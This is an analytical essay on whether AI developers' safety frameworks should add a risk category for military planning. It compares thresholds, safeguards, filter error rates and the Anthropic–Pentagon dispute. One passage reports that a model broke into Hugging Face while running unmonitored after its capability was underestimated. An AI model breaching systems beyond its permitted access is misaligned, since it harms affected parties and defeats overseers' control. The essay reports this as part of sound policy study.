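Military planning could meet OpenAI's "net new" test even though general staffs organised invasions long before 2021, because the definition also covers scale, cost and who the actor is. For example, an amphibious operation would qualify if the state carrying it out could never have organised one before.

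The fixed 2021 baseline shows how much the danger has grown over several models. When deciding whether to withhold a particular model, it is still better to compare it with the best model that anyone can download.

OpenAI's cyber category shows what crossing a threshold can lead to. In August 2026, the company found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached its Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two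 weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The company also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, so the threshold probably wasn't the only cause. Further tests had convinced OpenAI by September that Astra did meet the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra*.

If Astra had instead turned out to be the world's best campaign planner, nothing in the framework would have required a pause.

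The episode also shows that safeguards depend on measuring capability accurately. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Developers have tested cyber skills for years and still made that mistake, and they have much less experience testing military planning.

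### Four abilities, four answers

| Ability | Severity | Model's causal share | Measurability | Threshold | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Very high if the actor has forces | Perhaps large for a small state | Possible but expensive | Can be drafted | Would mostly affect lawful users |
| Logistics | High, through the operation it supports | Small where good solvers exist | Easy | Older software may already pass | Would affect ordinary businesses |
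| Targeting | From one victim to a whole campaign | Large for people without engineers | Partly, in simulators | Possible after hardware tests | Fairly narrow for guidance software |
| Wargaming | Extreme if a leader follows bad nuclear advice | Unknown | Behaviour yes, quality of advice no | None yet | Rules on who relies on it |

A threshold for planning is easier to write than one might expect, because Anthropic has already written a similar one for new biological weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold when a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A planning version might read: "A state that already has troops, ships and supplies could use the model to plan a joint operation that would otherwise require officers it cannot recruit." The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic has in mind perhaps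 hundreds of specialists worldwide, while far more officers have probably worked on a joint plan, and an ally can lend some.

The safeguard is a bigger problem. Suppose a million people ask a model for help with large transport plans, and 100 of them are preparing an unlawful attack. A filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else:

correct share of blocks = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

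More than 99 in 100 blocks would affect shipping firms, relief agencies and lawful military staffs. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly stop only about one lawful user in 11,000. A plan to land 600 tonnes of equipment by day three looks much the same whoever is landing it, so a filter would struggle to pick out the harmful plans. Harmful requests are rare in biology too, but a dangerous virus protocol contains distinctive material that a filter can look for.

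**Logistics** is the easiest of the four to measure and probably the worst candidate for a threshold. Optimization solvers already produce excellent schedules, so a filter would mainly stop models from helping people use those solvers, which would hinder everyday work at businesses such as supermarkets. Logistics scores would still be an inexpensive early warning, since a model that suddenly gets much better at rebuilding a disrupted supply network may also have become better at planning military campaigns.

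Targeting should be split into finding people and guiding drones. Finding people from their posts takes little expertise, and downloadable models did it nearly as well as Claude in Anthropic's September tests. The gap between models is wider for drone guidance software, and few people outside the arms and robotics industries need software that steers an aircraft into a moving vehicle. A developer could therefore refuse it to unverified users with little disruption to legitimate work.

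The case for a separate category is weak on severity. Guidance software most helps people who have no engineers, and a few of them with a few drones are unlikely to kill thousands. An army could kill that many, but it has its own engineers and so gains less from the software. Google DeepMind's latest framework could accommodate this lower severity, because it adds lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind currently uses these "tracked capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and misalignment, and may add others.

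A capability threshold is hardly suited to wargaming, where the danger is that a government takes advice from a model that is biased towards escalation or changes its answer from run to run. A less capable model could be worse in both respects. This is a reliability problem, so it calls for testing by the buyer and rules on who may rely on the software.

### The case for a planning category

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, give many of the reasons for taking this ability seriously, though they don't propose a separate risk category. They work at OpenAI and interviewed senior national security officials and researchers. They focus on general models that plan, reason and coordinate, leaving out image recognition and the last stages of targeting. In their view, learning to deal with AI's effects on relations between states will be at least as important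 as managing cyber and biological risks. OpenAI has thresholds for both of those risks but none for this one.

Their most specific argument is that it matters how far ahead a planner can see, because some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. Pruet and colleagues give the reorganisation of supply lines as a classic example. At the port, the fighters might deliberately leave a coast road open. Convoys speed up, the force moves its stocks to the coast, and it closes the inland depot. On the sixth move the fighters cut the road, leaving the port with no supplies. A staff that looks only five moves ahead misses this trap, but looking one move further is enough to avoid it. A small gain in planning depth can therefore have a sudden, large effect.

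A simple model shows how quickly depth could grow. If a planner predicts each step correctly with probability q, the chance of getting k steps in a row right is qᵏ. The number of steps at which that chance falls to one half is

k = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

If q is the chance of predicting each step correctly, a planner can predict about six steps ahead when q is 90% and about thirteen when it is 95%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, and the side with the longer horizon could set traps that the other can't foresee. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they wouldn't be in a war, and nobody seems to have measured q for models or staffs. The argument is a good reason to measure planning depth, but doesn't show that any current model has an advantage.

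The case for a separate category is stronger because experienced campaign planners are scarce and take decades to train. A model could give a small state expertise it couldn't quickly get any other way, and could let a larger power run several operations with the staff it used to need for one.

Pruet and colleagues also describe how AI could shift the balance of power. If military benefits grow gradually as a country invests in AI, a rival that is behind has little reason to attack. If the benefits arrive suddenly, the rival may prefer to strike before it falls permanently behind. Very expensive models would leave the advantage with the United States and perhaps China, while cheap ones could give small groups destabilising abilities.

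This argument strongly supports monitoring the ability but gives little support for the usual safeguards, such as filters and bans. In the dangerous scenario, the leading country is a lawful customer using the model as intended, so those safeguards wouldn't reassure its rival.

The question is more urgent for open-weight models. A developer can't restrict these models after release, so it has to test them for dangerous planning ability beforehand, and it is more likely to run those tests if its framework requires them.

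### Objections and replies

Most people who would use a planning model have legitimate reasons to do so. Supporters of a separate category can reply that this is also true of biology and cybersecurity, where the abilities that could cause harm also help to cure diseases and fix software. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can block a small part of biology and leave nearly all of medicine available, but nobody has shown how to separate a small harmful part of planning from the rest.

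A second objection is that military planning is just general management. A model that gets better at scheduling deliveries or construction work will also get better at supplying an invasion, so a threshold for planning might amount to a limit on general competence. But developers already have risk categories for broad abilities. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A planning threshold could similarly be set at the point where a model is as useful as an experienced operations officer.

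Developers would find it hard to measure a model's capability for military planning. Google DeepMind points out that it can judge automated AI research partly from its own progress, because it doesn't expect outsiders to try significantly harder than it does. A developer can observe thousands of its own researchers, but it has no military planning staff, so it would depend on trials with officers from outside the company or on results that governments prefer to keep secret.

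The third objection is that even with better plans, operations would still be limited by forces, fuel, ships and an institution's willingness to use new software. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate the technology. The objection is convincing for the novices in the port example, but less so for the small state. Adoption may also go faster in a small headquarters with few established procedures than in the Pentagon, although that is a guess.

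States can build their own planning tools. Researchers in China have described a planning system based on DeepSeek, and anyone can download Kimi K3. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, withholding a closed model delays a state by at most about six months. Supporters of a separate category can reply that six months matters in a crisis, and that some of the gap may come from tools and expertise that are harder to copy than a model.

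Developers disagree about how much the availability of similar models should count when assessing risk. Google DeepMind can treat the added risk of releasing a model as low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. For military planning, DeepMind's approach could make a threshold irrelevant as soon as one capable open model appeared. Anthropic's approach would keep the risk on record, which is useful to governments even when the company decides to release the model.

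I would give the second and fourth objections less weight than the first. A broad ability can still have a threshold, and a temporary delay can still be worthwhile, but a threshold without a workable safeguard adds paperwork and does little to reduce risk.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also restrict what customers do with a model, however capable it is. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, its only two exceptions. On 27 February, the day before the Iran campaign began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk.

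Operational planning wasn't in dispute. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had listed it among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

A use restriction depends on what the model is used for, while a capability threshold depends on how good the model is, so either can apply without the other. Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon couldn't put even a mediocre model in charge of an autonomous weapon, although that model wouldn't reach a planning threshold. It could use a superb model, which would reach the threshold, to plan the reopening of a port under fire.

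A restriction on use works only if the developer can see what the customer is doing, which is hard on a classified network, and the customer can't easily switch to another supplier. The Pentagon had several suppliers. A capability threshold doesn't need the customer's agreement, but the safeguards it triggers usually have exceptions. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. If military planning had similar safeguards, allied armed forces would probably be among the first to get an exemption. The category would then constrain small states and unverified users much more than the largest armies.

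### Who should set the threshold

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to developers setting these thresholds. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that democratic deliberation should determine how much risk to human life is acceptable. Nuclear and other safety-critical systems have to meet established risk standards. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced those standards with vaguer ones of their own and used talk of an arms race to justify faster military adoption.

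Khlaaf and West think conventional military uses of AI can also do harm. In an earlier paper with Meredith Whittaker, they argued that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting. They agree that the frameworks have a gap, but they don't trust developers to fill it.

The objection is strong when a threshold decides what is acceptable. Anthropic sells Claude to armed forces and competes with companies that do the same, so it has a financial interest in where the threshold is set. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. A company-written threshold for military planning could also make a product look safe for war just because it scored below the threshold.

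The argument is weaker as an objection to testing. A developer can measure how much a model helps a planning staff and give the result to a regulator without deciding how much help is too much. No public authority has published a standard for this, and any that wanted to write one would need those measurements. The dispute with the Pentagon also shows that it matters which part of the government decides, since the department that buys the model is a poor judge of the limits on its own use. A legislature, or a regulator independent of both buyer and seller, would come closer to what Khlaaf and West want.

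### Four options

A full category would give planning its own threshold and safeguards. It would attract the most money and attention, but developers would have to set the threshold without any public measurement of how much AI improves campaign planning, and then respond with filters that mostly block lawful users. The category might also achieve less than its supporters expect. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its recommended safety standards regardless of what competitors do, so if a model crossed a planning threshold in its policy, the company might publish an argument instead of pausing.

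A monitored category without thresholds suits planning better. OpenAI calls its version Research Categories, and promises to develop threat models for them, improve the measurements and share summaries where feasible. They already include nuclear and radiological threats, on which OpenAI plans to consult the US government because they involve classified information. The same arrangement would work for campaign planning, with TRAINS running the parts of a trial that need real data.

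Covering military ability under existing risk categories would be quicker than creating a new one. Weapons design already fits Anthropic's threshold for automated research, if the company starts testing for it. An unreliable model inside a headquarters could fall under the category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic expects may eventually apply to government systems. But no existing category would cover a conventional campaign planned by people using a model that follows their instructions, and supporters of a new category worry most about this case.

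Rules on who may use a model, and for what, suit logistics and wargaming. A developer could verify customers who want to connect a model to military data, and a defence ministry could forbid its staff from relying on a model's nuclear advice. Such rules don't require measuring the model's capability. But they have no effect on downloaded models, and the Pentagon dispute shows how fragile they are when the customer is a government.

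The options can be combined. On present evidence, the case for a threshold is strongest for guidance software. It should probably be set at a lower level, like DeepMind's, once someone has tested whether simulator scores predict performance on real drones. Planning should be monitored, using logistics tests, which are easier to run, to give warning between human trials.

Monitoring needs a deadline, or military planning could remain a research category indefinitely. A developer could commit to running a trial within a year and state beforehand what result would make it reconsider. For example, it might propose a full threshold if the share of small-state officers' plans that were viable was at least 15 percentage points higher with its model than with the best downloadable one, and if simulations confirmed the graders' verdicts. It would also have to name a safeguard that blocks few lawful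 users, such as identity checks for customers who build planning systems around the model. If it couldn't find one, it should give the results to a regulator and say so publicly.
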